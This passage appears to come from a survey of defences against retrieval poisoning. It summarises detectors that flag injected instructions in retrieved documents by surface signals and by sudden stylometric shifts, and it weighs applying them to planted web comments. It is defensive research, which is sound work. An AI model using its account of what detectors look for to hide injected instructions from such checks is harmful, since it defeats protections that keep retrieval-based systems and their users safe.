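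Detectors for retrieval poisoning combine fewer surface features. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) describes one with five signals, including suspicious phrases, excessive capital letters and repetition, contradictions within a document, and unusual embeddings. A document that repeats an instruction in capitals could easily trigger several of these signals, although the paper calls them independent. Mohanty and colleagues combine three scores, based on clues such as repeated words and whether the document contains the user's question. The second clue has no equivalent in training data.

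A method from *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) might be easier to adapt. It is based on the assumption that an instruction inserted into a document has a second author, whose style may differ from the first author's. The detector calculates nine features for every 50-token window, including average word length, punctuation, capital letters and variety of vocabulary, and looks for sudden changes. Adding it to 26 pattern-matching detectors raised their F1 score from 0.889 to 1.000 on artificial prompt injections, with no false positives on long harmless texts.

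Planted comments also add a second author to a web page, so the same features could in principle reveal them. But ordinary comments, quotations and advertisements add other authors too. A developer would have to measure how often the style changes on clean pages with comment sections before using this method on a crawl.
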